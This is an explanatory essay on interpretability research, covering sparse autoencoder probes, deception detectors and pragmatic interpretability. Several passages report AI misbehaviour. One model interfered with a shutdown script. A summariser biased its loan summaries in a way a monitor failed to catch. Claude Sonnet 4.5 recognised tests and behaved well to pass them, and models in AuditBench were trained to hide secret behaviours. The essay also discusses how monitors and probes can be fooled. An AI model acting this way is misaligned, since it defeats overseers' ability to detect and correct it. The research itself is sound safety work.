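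A sparse probe uses only a few latents from an autoencoder's dictionary. If each latent represents one concept, and harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts such as danger and violence, the latents for those concepts should be the most useful, and the probe would have few other inputs from which to learn spurious correlations, such as one with text length.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution ones. Single latents did much worse and could not even fit the training set. Probes with more latents, up to 50, were nearly perfect on in-distribution prompts but clearly worse than the linear probe on out-of-distribution ones, where the team had expected them to outperform it.

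Smith and colleagues asked whether the gap to the linear probe came from their particular autoencoders. The ones Gemma Scope provided for the chat model were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, and not on the model's own replies. The team both trained new autoencoders and fine-tuned the old ones on real chats. The two approaches helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap. Adding the harmful-intent prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

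The team also trained an ordinary linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. This table gives the resulting drop in performance:

| Autoencoder | Training | Test, same kind | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The reconstruction was almost as good as the original on familiar prompts, but the loss was 16 to 27 times as large on unfamiliar ones. Someone who checked only familiar prompts would have concluded that the autoencoder kept everything important.

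An AUROC of 0.999 isn't enough to make the linear probe a working monitor. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, but a monitor also needs a threshold for deciding which prompts to flag. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) gives the example of a deployed classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 that caught only 30 per cent of harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the benign but harmful-sounding prompts in an independent set. Smith and colleagues included such prompts in their test, but another team's might have been harder. These problems don't strengthen the case for the autoencoders, which did worse than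 the probe on the same prompts.

### Four possible reasons

Smith and colleagues admitted that the result confused them. They were no longer sure that even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. They listed four things that could have gone wrong:

| Possible reason | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| Harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts | Even a perfect autoencoder would fail, so the method may not suit the task |
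| It is a simple combination, but the latents capture those concepts imprecisely | Better training might fix it |
| The dictionary lacks some of the concepts | Better training might fix it |
| The dictionary represents accidental patterns as well as it represents real ones | Someone would have to remove the misleading latents by hand |

They guessed that several of these reasons applied at once. One version of the first is that "harmful" means different things to different labellers. If so, it is odd that a linear probe trained on one set of labels worked so well on others.

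The reconstruction test helps somewhat in choosing among the four explanations. The probe in that test could use everything in the reconstruction, however many latents contributed to it, so the number of latents needed to express harmful intent can't explain its failure. The autoencoder must have lost or distorted something that mattered for unfamiliar prompts, which points to a faulty dictionary. It is less clear whether a faulty dictionary accounts for the whole gap.

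A reader who commented on the post worried instead that the model might have its own concept, close to harmful intent but not the same, which the reader called "schmarmful". An autoencoder that correctly found this concept would still do worse than a probe trained on human labels. Hewitt and colleagues had this possibility in mind when they proposed marking a machine's version of a concept with a subscript. The reader suggested testing whether latents predict what the model does next, such as refusing, instead of how people label the prompt. That would be a fairer test of whether autoencoders find the model's concepts, but a monitor for harmful requests has to find what people mean by harmful.

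### One hundred and thirteen more tasks

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Rajamanoharan and Nanda, offers a broader basis for judging the method than a single task. It compares performance on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and whether one statement follows from another. The researchers mainly used Gemma 2 9B with the Gemma Scope autoencoders, and repeated the core tests on a Llama model.

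For each task, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on them. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, ranging from logistic regression (a common way to fit a linear probe) to small neural networks.

Someone who tries enough autoencoder probes and reports the best test score will probably find one that does well by luck. To prevent this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the best validation score from a "quiver" of methods, and only then looked at its test score. They did this with and without autoencoder probes in the quiver. Adding a method can lower the test score. For example, if an autoencoder probe beats logistic regression by 0.91 to 0.90 in validation but loses by 0.88 to 0.89 on the test, including it lowers the test score by 0.01.

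With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected that, since an autoencoder discards some information. They thought its advantage would show up in harder conditions, so they tried four:

- as few as two training examples
- classes as unequal as 5 to 95 per cent
- up to half of the training labels corrupted
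- test data that differed from the training data, for example because it was in another language

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that adding sparse autoencoder probes to a set of standard probing methods brought no meaningful gain on average at any level of data scarcity or class imbalance. Validation scores would have been misleading when labels were corrupted or the test data differed from the training data, so in those cases the paper compared an autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. The autoencoder probe did no better with corrupted labels, and it often generalised worse to the changed data.

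Their follow-up work is relevant to the four possible reasons. One task was to tell whether a text contained the phrase "living room". A single latent did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French. The latent was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", was therefore too broad, making this a clear case of a latent that captures a concept imprecisely.

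The researchers also asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank the latents in three probes by relevance, so they could drop the ones that looked accidental. Dropping them raised the out-of-distribution score on two tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the drop in score from familiar to unfamiliar data. Three tasks are too few to be sure, but misleading latents seem to be a small part of the problem.

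Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier reported that autoencoder probes had a slight advantage in detecting misuse related to biology. They had used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues also took the highest value, the autoencoder probes' win rate rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the researchers added an ordinary probe that could learn which tokens to attend to, the autoencoder probes' win rate fell to 8.7 per cent.

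In a post about the paper, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels wrote that they had really wanted autoencoders to win, but that the method repeatedly looked promising only until they built a stronger baseline.

They also tested eight autoencoder designs from the previous two years, including the Gated and JumpReLU designs from Nanda's team. Newer designs were slightly better for probing, but the difference was not statistically significant. The team's work on shrinkage and thresholds, which had improved reconstruction, did not clearly improve detection.

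### Finding faults in the data

Autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. Early in the project, they found that one of the latents that best separated Alpaca's prompts from HarmBench's seemed to respond to question marks. Every harmful prompt was an instruction and only Alpaca contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by spotting questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before running the tests, and doubted they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone.

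So the autoencoder contributed to the linear probe's success. Without the cleaning, the probe would presumably have learned the accidental patterns too and generalised less well.

Kantamneni and colleagues had similar results. In a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's, a latent that responded mainly to punctuation scored 0.82. The AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. In CoLA, a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent's predictions repeatedly differed from the labels and were often correct. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25 per cent of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On those sentences, the latent did considerably better than logistic regression, which had learned from the faulty labels.

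Even here, simpler methods could find the same faults. Logistic regression also picked out the mislabelled sentences, and the human-or-AI probe was most active on punctuation when run over 2.8 million tokens of other text. Still, Kantamneni and Engels found the work considerably easier with autoencoders, because Neuronpedia already had labelled latents. They also noted that a probe combines everything it has learned into one score, so their simpler method might miss an accidental pattern that was only the second or third most important. Autoencoders therefore seem to have an advantage, though the researchers did not measure how much time they save.

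### Would random directions do as well?

Autoencoders might have found the model's real features even if they are poor detectors. Researchers usually argue for this by showing that latents reconstruct activations well and that people or language models can describe them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such measures can distinguish a proper dictionary from a largely random one.

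They began with artificial activations built from known features, so they could check which features the autoencoders recovered. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding together about 20 of 3,200 features. As in real models, some features were common and most were rare. All four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, but three of them, including JumpReLU, recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. This supports Lieberum and colleagues' warning that a dictionary can miss some features altogether.

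For real activations, mostly from Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with one part fixed at random. In one version, the decoder's directions never moved from their random starting points. In another, the encoder's directions were fixed instead. A "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move, as long as its cosine similarity to the starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. They summarise the comparison as follows:

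| Measure | Fully trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, judged by a language model | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These figures make the random dictionaries look better than they were. The soft-frozen version, which came closest to full training, isn't very random. Each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so it can turn by about 37 degrees. That is enough to raise its similarity to a real feature from 0 to 0.6. The encoder has no such limit. With the decoder completely fixed, the variation explained fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts was at most 0.62, so an autoencoder does learn something from training.

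The detection result is harder to dismiss. At one level of sparsity, the dictionary with completely fixed decoder directions scored 0.70 with a single latent, the same as the trained dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match any given concept by chance. They conclude only that the usual measures aren't enough to establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

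Part of the problem is how autoencoders are measured. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the standard tests repeatedly on the same autoencoder. For the one-latent detection test, which uses five datasets, he calculated that two single runs must differ by about 0.035 before the difference means much. The gap in the table is smaller, at 0.03, although Korznikov and colleagues ran three seeds, which would make a smaller gap detectable. Two other standard tests were worse. On some settings, their scores fell during training, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one.

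Chanin found that the most reliable test was the one based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. On artificial data, autoencoders that had recovered the true features better also tended to get higher probing scores. So probing measures an aspect of an autoencoder's quality, and the negative results come from the best available test.

Smith and colleagues objected to averaging interpretability scores equally over all latents. A dictionary could have 990 clear latents, each active on one token in 10,000, and 10 unreadable ones, each active on half of all tokens. By the usual average, 99 per cent of it would be interpretable. But each token would activate, on average, about five unreadable latents and only 0.1 clear ones, so someone trying to understand the model would find almost nothing readable. They recommended also reporting an average that weights each latent by how often it is active.

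High interpretability doesn't guarantee usefulness either. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 autoencoders and ranked them by interpretability and by how well their latents steered a model's answers. The rank correlation was about 0.30, so the two rankings put roughly 65 per cent of pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. When they kept only the latents that seemed best for steering, the correlation disappeared.

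### Discovery instead of detection

Defenders of autoencoders reply that detection was the wrong test. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the negative results all come from tasks in which the researcher names a concept in advance and then tries to detect it, steer towards it or remove it, which many other methods can also do. The positive results come from tasks where the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for.

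One example starts with news headlines and the number of clicks each received. An autoencoder turns the headlines into thousands of candidate concepts, a computer picks those that predict clicks, and a language model describes them. Another study used the same approach to show that the human ratings used to train chatbots sometimes favoured toxic answers. An auditor would want this kind of finding because nobody had to suspect the problem beforehand.

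Discovery also tolerates mistakes better than monitoring does. If a latent suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks, a researcher can check by labeling the headlines directly, so it doesn't matter if the latent misses half of the ones about protests. A monitor has no such second step, so every protest headline it misses is an error.

This is a good argument, and it fits the experience with question marks and faulty labels, but it is narrower than it may sound. Peng and colleagues count a concept as unknown if the researcher didn't know it was the answer, even if the concept itself is as familiar as "surprise". Kim was concerned with concepts that people don't have at all, and describing each latent in ordinary English would tend to hide those.

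A related defence is that a probe needs labelled examples, which may not exist. Sam Marks of Anthropic made this argument in an exchange with members of Nanda's team. Suppose one model tells people what it believes, and another tells them what they already believe. The two give the same answer whenever the person is right. If the developers can't tell when people are wrong, they have no examples that separate the two models, so they can't train a probe to tell them apart.

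Marks and his colleagues had tried this on a simpler problem. Their classifier guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied on gender, because gender and profession were perfectly correlated in its training data. With an autoencoder, a person could read the latents that the classifier used and switch off those about gender, without any examples that separated gender from profession. Later work found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought, but held that the argument still applies where no such shortcut exists. Another participant doubted that the problem would come up often, since developers could put the effort into making the missing data instead.

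Marks also disputed what the March test had shown. Even if an autoencoder split activations perfectly into concepts people understand, he saw no strong reason for a probe on a few of those concepts to generalise better. He thought the test counted against a general hope about interpretability. He also didn't regard a linear probe as interpretability when people only use its output and never study its direction.

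Nanda replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that a method defended on practical grounds should be useful for such tasks. He would have been happy with a result close to the probe's, but he took the large gap as a sign that the autoencoders had not found the right concepts. He agreed that most of their good applications were in discovery, but was unsure whether that justified making them the field's main focus.

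Discovery would matter most for safety in audits. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) explains that a model has to represent a secret internally to use it, so a method that reads activations might find a secret that the model won't reveal. Marks and his colleagues had set up an auditing game in which investigators looked for a model's hidden objective. Autoencoders at first seemed to be the best tool, but searching the training data by meaning turned out to work well too. Only investigators who have the training data can use that method.

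In a later, larger test, sparse autoencoders gave little help in identifying hidden behaviours in any type of model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have such behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit to them. An AI agent then investigated each model. It identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs using only ordinary conversation, and in 58 per cent using a tool that had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue.

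The agent was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often failed to use good evidence from its tools, so a better investigator might get more from the same latents. But asking questions worked better than using the autoencoders, even though the models in this test had the sort of unannounced behaviour that autoencoders are supposed to help discover.

Autoencoders may also be useful for checking probes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for whether Gemma 2 9B treats a statement as true, at the same layer Smith and colleagues used. They ranked the latents by how closely each lined up with the probe, and separately by how strongly each affected the model's answer of "true" or "false". Only about 12 per cent of the top latents appeared in both lists. Removing latents that appeared in both changed up to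 27 per cent of the model's answers, while removing the same number that appeared only in the probe's list changed about 6 per cent. Much of what the probe detected therefore had little effect on the model's answers. A monitor can still work with such a probe, but it might fail if the model changed and those signals no longer correlated with the ones that affect its answers.

### What the team cut back

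Smith and colleagues called their probing results disheartening, but wrote that these alone would not have changed their research direction. Other groups had reported failures when using autoencoders to remove dangerous knowledge from models or to steer them. Researchers were also finding more faults in autoencoders, and when autoencoders did beat fair baselines, it was mostly on rather contrived tasks, such as stopping a model from writing one kind of code. The team thought that good uses would be easier to find if autoencoders were a great step forward.

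The team therefore made research to understand and improve autoencoders a low priority "for the moment". It kept them as a tool, especially for investigating strange behaviour and checking datasets. It suspected that the field had invested too much in autoencoders, but it did not call them useless or tell others to stop. It recommended that those who continued this research focus less on reconstructing activations with fewer latents and more on finding out why autoencoders fail at practical tasks.

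The DeepMind team still considered understanding the concepts inside language models a crucial problem, and said it might return to autoencoders if someone made progress on their main faults. In the meantime, it planned to study models deliberately trained to deceive, models that reason in writing before they answer, and the differences between models.

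## Can a conversation with the model be trusted, or must it be inspected?

In June 2025, three months after his team cut back its research on autoencoders, Nanda co-wrote a paper with Kim and three others about a very different way to understand a model, which is to have the model explain itself. They call this agentic interpretability. They propose a research programme and report no experiments, so all their examples are hypothetical.

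Their definition requires the model to help proactively, for example by clearing up a confusion that the user hasn't asked about. The explanation must take many turns of conversation, and the model and the user must each build a mental model of what the other knows and is likely to do. The model's mental model of the user can be as simple as remembering that she has never heard of gravitational waves, or it can be an explicit map of what she does and doesn't understand.

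Without an understanding of the user, a model can only guess what the user needs or explain everything at length. Most interpretability research treats an explanation as a means to something else, such as fixing a fault. Kim and colleagues also value the user's understanding of the model for its own sake, and want people to keep up with models as the models become more capable.

Probes, autoencoders and circuits belong to inspective interpretability, in which researchers study the model's internals without needing its cooperation. Inspection usually produces something people can share and debate, such as a circuit diagram. A conversation is different for every user, so Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting. These summaries would help people compare their conversations, but they wouldn't show that the model's explanation was true,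 because the model would write them too.

### The chess tutor

In the AlphaZero study, the grandmasters learned from puzzles and could not ask questions. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It works out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It then introduces a word, "super_chess_37", for one of its own concepts, and sets puzzles slightly beyond what the player can solve alone. The word would come from neologism learning. The choice of puzzles follows the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn most from tasks they can manage only with guidance.

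Another example is a model trained on a software project's whole history, including failed experiments and developers' discussions. It would suggest ideas that the developers had overlooked, based on what they seemed not to know.

The paper also describes the prediction test that the chess study lacked. Let x be an input, y the model's answer, and c = f(x, y) the model's verdict on the pair, such as whether it rates the answer as good. After the conversation, the user guesses the verdict on new cases, and researchers count how often she is right. If she matches the model on 11 of 20 answers before the conversation and on 17 of 20 afterwards, she has probably learned something about how the model judges answers. To attribute the improvement to the conversation, researchers would also need a control group that studied the same examples without talking to the model.

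Such comparisons are hard to control because the user's replies are part of the method, and each person gets a different lesson. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for users during development. If researchers can't get the machine's assessment directly, they would have to rely on a practical measure, such as whether the player's chess rating improves.

A more basic difficulty is that models can explain little of their own behavior. The paper compares them to native speakers, who produce fluent sentences but can't state the rules of grammar. It suggests that the user and model could work out the reasons together, with the user posing hypothetical cases and the model responding. That seems sensible, but the evidence would then come from the model's behavior in those cases, and its explanation would only be a source of ideas.

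### Questions during surgery

The paper's most ambitious proposal is "open-model surgery", which Kim and colleagues compare to brain surgery on a patient who is awake and talking. Researchers would switch off connections or amplify activations inside the model and ask it to explain what had changed. If they suppressed a direction that they think represents awareness of being tested, and the model's answers changed, a deceptive model would have to explain the difference without contradicting what the researchers can see for themselves. Kim and colleagues also expect a long interrogation to be hard for a model that is hiding something, but they offer no evidence that lying is harder for a model than telling the truth.

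An honest model might also fail this test by giving a wrong explanation if it doesn't know why it behaves as it does. The intervention might also disturb the model in ways that never happen in normal use, as Lieberum and colleagues suspected when they patched Chinchilla. Researchers would first have to find out how often honest models contradict themselves under the same intervention. They would also need to know what the altered component does, a problem that inspection has not yet solved.

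Kim and colleagues mostly accept that conversation and inspection serve different purposes. Conversation is for learning from cooperative models, including learning things no person knows. Inspection is better when the stakes are high and the model may be deceptive, because important behaviour can easily go unnoticed in a conversation. They wrote that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and that people should use this period to catch up.

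This division depends on already knowing whether the model is cooperating. In some cases that hardly matters. For example, a chess player can test her tutor's advice by playing it. But a developer who asks a model about its aims can't test the answer this way.

### What readers objected to

In *Agentic Interpretability*, a forum post about their paper, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) presented agentic interpretability as a strategy against gradual disempowerment, the worry that people will lose influence little by little as AI systems take over their work and decisions. One reader objected that the cause would be incentives, since people can see the danger coming and having a model explain it would not stop companies from handing over control. A reply conceded that agentic interpretability was not an answer to the problem, but held that it would help by making it less costly to keep someone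 involved who understands what is going on. The objection seems right about the cause, and the reply claims much less than the post's title does.

Another reader asked how the AI would get a good model of itself. One author pointed to research on how teachers and students come to understand each other. The reader replied that this was interesting but answered a different question. The paper comes closest to an answer in its remarks on working things out together.

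Nanda, who wrote that he had mostly helped with wording and framing, added his own view below the post. His main aim was still to interpret models that might be deceptive, and he didn't think agentic interpretability was especially suited to that. He liked it because he thought researchers should try simple things first. His team often found that careful prompting solved a problem without autoencoders, and he wanted to know when such methods can be trusted. He also worried that models that understood human psychology better might become better at deceiving people.

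That summer he described to Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, a case in which simple methods helped explain a model's behaviour. In an experiment, a model working through maths problems had interfered with a script that was going to shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This suggested that the model had treated the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing its task, or the script as a puzzle it was supposed to solve. When the team told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, it stopped interfering. It allowed the shutdown even when they said they would delete it and replace it with a better model.

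The team found a possible explanation in the model's written reasoning, then tested it by changing the prompt. But the model had no apparent reason to hide its confusion, so the case is weak evidence about a model that does have something to hide.

### How much inspection can promise

In 2022 Nanda argued that looking inside a model could catch one clever enough to fool every other test. He withdrew much of that claim in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He no longer expected current research, in interpretability or anything else, to produce highly reliable checks on superintelligent systems. He suggested a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for "highly reliable". He thought the old argument had applied a stricter standard to behavioural tests than to interpretability.

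Some of Nanda's reasons are familiar from the work on autoencoders, which miss features and can't be checked against a list of true ones. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy habits and special cases alongside their tidier structure. Nanda guessed that deception would be in the tidier part but couldn't be sure. The hardest task is to prove that something is absent, and he did not know whether understanding 99 per cent of a model would be enough to rule out deception.

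In the discussion of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. Someone pointed out in reply that an autoencoder's reconstruction can carry information nobody has understood, for instance in the exact values of its latents. Another reader mentioned a probe from Apollo Research that detected strategic deception with 95 to 99 per cent accuracy. Nanda answered that he would be "shocked" if probes gave more than 99 per cent confidence on unfamiliar data from new generations of models.

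He recommended combining several imperfect safeguards. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning misses 10 of every 100 deceptive acts, and a probe misses 30. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss only about 3. If the probe's 30 misses include the monitor's 10, the probe adds nothing. An inaccurate probe can therefore be useful if it fails in different cases from the other safeguards.

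Nanda kept part of his original intuition, telling Wiblin that he would find it much harder to evade a good brain scan than to evade someone reading his notebook over his shoulder. He also repeated his warning about training models against such tools. In the full interview, published by 80,000 Hours, he compared a guarantee against deception to a guarantee that a particular person will never betray you. He still thought that "mediumly reliably finding deceptive AI" would be very useful.

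### No answer key

Even a claim of medium reliability must be tested on cases where the answer is known. In the harmful-intent study, a person could read each prompt and decide whether it was harmful, but text alone often doesn't show whether a model meant to deceive. Gerard Boxo, who has trained deception probes, therefore considers probes reasonable for detecting jailbreaks but thinks evaluating them on internal deception will require better methods.

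Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argued that the field lacked the examples it needed. They were interested in strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They adapted a scale from research on animals to separate this from behaviour that merely misleads:

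| Level | Animal or human example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | A stick insect looks like a twig | An image generator learns to produce pictures that another network can't tell from real ones |
| Conditioned | An opossum plays dead when threatened | A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice |
| Strategic | A poker player bluffs | A model does badly on a test because it reasons that this will get it released |

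The last two levels are easy to confuse. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be exploiting its owner's beliefs, or may just have learned that whining opens the door. One could check whether the dog changes its approach when its owner is clearly sceptical.

Smith and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a model trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decided whether to approve them. The training rewarded bias against certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of those nationalities more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. The model may have planned this, but they think it more likely picked up a habit. If so, a detector of strategic deception should not flag the case, and a researcher who had labelled it deceptive would wrongly record a missed detection.

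Role-play makes a model's honesty harder to judge. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents. The president asks whether everything is secure after an incident that nobody else knows about. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. MASK would count the answer as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed it was talking to a president or meant to mislead anyone.

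Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see MASK prompts in real use. All except Gemma rated most parts of MASK much less plausible than a set of prompts written by real software developers. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have prompted this suspicion. They have similar doubts about a popular scenario, used in the Apollo work on probes that Chughtai co-wrote, in which a model plays a trading bot that can lie to its manager about insider trading.

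In another test, a user tells the model to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter, and says the right answer will help them build a biological weapon. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then said it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. The wrong answer alone looks like a deliberate lie, but a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to reveal its aim. Smith and colleagues think Gemma was probably caught between refusing and following the format instruction, though they allow that it may have been trying to deceive and doing it badly.

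A prompt can also change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it claimed to be Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. When they told it to "pretend" to be Qwen, it dropped the role once asked to stop role-playing. The same request nearly always made it drop the characters in MASK. Smith and colleagues conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen may really have changed its belief about itself, in which case its false answer was honest.

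Sometimes the labels are wrong for a simpler reason. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a church's assistant and is told that the staff are aware of rodents in the building. When a visitor asked about this, the model admitted that the staff knew but invented reassuring details, including a pest control company. MASK checks only what the answer says about whether the staff knew, so it marked the answer honest.

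All these judgements depend on what the model believes, and researchers learn that largely by talking to it. Smith and colleagues attribute a belief to a model if doing so helps predict its behaviour. For ordinary facts, they can ask the same question in several ways and compare the answers. But a model keeping up a lie will answer those questions falsely too, so they have to rely on what it said in other contexts, where its beliefs may have been different. Researchers therefore have little to check a detector against when they can't trust conversation, which is when inspection was meant to help.

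### Ways to get better examples

One way to simplify the problem is to look for lies instead of deception, where a lie is any statement the model believes to be false. Smith and colleagues think this could help, but it still requires knowing what the model believes, and it is unclear whether a character's lines in a role-play should count as lies. A researcher who helped create a benchmark that takes this approach was more hopeful, arguing that researchers can measure a model's belief in many factual statements. That seems plausible for general knowledge, but less so for a model's beliefs about its own situation, which matter more for strategic deception.

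Another option is to label a case as deceptive when the model writes in its chain of thought that it intends to deceive. Such labels are usually clear, but any deception the model doesn't write about would be labelled honest, and a detector trained on these labels might only learn to recognise talk of deception. Smith and colleagues noted that the most sophisticated cases known in 2025 all involved written reasoning, and warned that later models might not need it.

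Researchers can also try to give a model a known belief by training it on documents that present an invented fact as true. This doesn't always work, particularly if the fact is implausible, so they still have to check whether the model believes it. Models that act as agents offer better evidence, because their actions can contradict their words. If a chatbot that only talks contradicts itself, researchers have no obvious way to tell which statement reflects what it believes.

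Researchers could use games to test a lie detector without having to label individual lies. If two copies of a model play a game that rewards bluffing, each should win about half the time. Researchers could then give one copy the detector. If that copy won 65 games out of 100, luck would be an unlikely explanation. The detector might still have learned something about the game instead of about lying, since in a game such as Werewolf a player's role largely determines whether lying is a good strategy. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest testing the detector on related games. They also found that models might struggle to lie without a private scratchpad, which is a practical obstacle because anyone allowed to read the scratchpad would not need a detector.

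Good examples of deception might not be enough to build a detector. Angelou and Smith, in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, warn that an intention need not correspond to any single variable inside a model. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another, without representing the idea internally. Each attack could simply result from its search for good moves. If deception worked the same way, a probe might have nothing consistent to detect. Smith and colleagues don't consider this exact mechanism very likely in language models, and they don't rule out that a detector trained on simple lies will work on strategic ones. They object that nobody can currently show that it does, and a company would want that evidence before pausing a release because of a detector's warning.

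Other researchers share the concern about evidence but are more hopeful about inspection. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by FAR.AI's deception team, argues that solving deception would reduce a broad class of risks. In February 2026, FAR.AI held a workshop for about 25 researchers, with Nanda among the speakers. According to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026), the participants agreed almost unanimously that any serious paper on detection must explain its method for determining whether a model is lying. They thought simple transcripts of models told to deceive were too easy or too unrealistic to be informative.

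Their favourite proposal was a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret task and another team tries to catch it, partly by questioning it. They also liked asking a model that behaves suspiciously about its motives and running the detector on its answers, where lies may be easier to identify than in the original behaviour. This combines conversation with inspection, much as Kim and colleagues had imagined, but nobody has to alter the model during the conversation.

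## Is full understanding needed, or is solving a given task enough?

At the start of December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it no longer aimed to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's year-long move to "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers pick a problem that matters for making AGI safe, use whatever method works and measure the result. The team still considers complete reverse-engineering a reasonable bet for some researchers, but doesn't want it to dominate the field. It concedes that it is giving up in a strictly technical sense, but says it feels good about its actual goal of making AGI go well.

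Some of their reasons come from disappointing results. Autoencoders still reconstruct activations with large errors, which show no sign of going away. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts often compensate, so the experiment doesn't clearly show what the disabled part does. Newer models also reason at length and use tools, which spreads a single decision over thousands of steps.

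The other main reason is that models have become more interesting to study. Some now recognise tests or cheat on tasks, which safety researchers could once only speculate about. The team's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before releasing it, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found none, because the model recognised the tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes how researchers took the activations for a prompt such as "you're in a test", subtracted the activations for a prompt about talking to a real user, and removed the resulting direction while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8 per cent.

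A single pair of prompts was enough, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers also understood very little about how Sonnet recognised a test. Nanda and his co-authors note that the direction might also carry something about misbehaviour, in which case removing it would have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, but they think this is unlikely.

### Proxy tasks and simple methods

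The long-term goal in that example is to stop future models from acting differently when tested. Nobody can experiment on future models, so researchers use a proxy task, in which they take a current model that recognises tests and try to suppress that behaviour. The team judges a proxy by asking whether success on it would convince them that they were closer to the goal.

They believe proxy tasks would have saved them time on autoencoders. In the first half of 2024 they worked on getting better reconstruction with fewer active latents. Nanda says he learned little from this work, because nobody knew what a given amount of error meant in practice. They learned much more from the harmful-intent test.

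A proxy task can also concern training. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom the team supervised, used data in which every example contained a misleading cue. Their task was to keep a model from learning the cue while leaving the data unchanged. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training.

Proxies can mislead too. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would do well on a benchmark but miss a model that lies without writing anything so obvious. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, objects more broadly to keeping interpretability's tools but judging them by a downstream metric.

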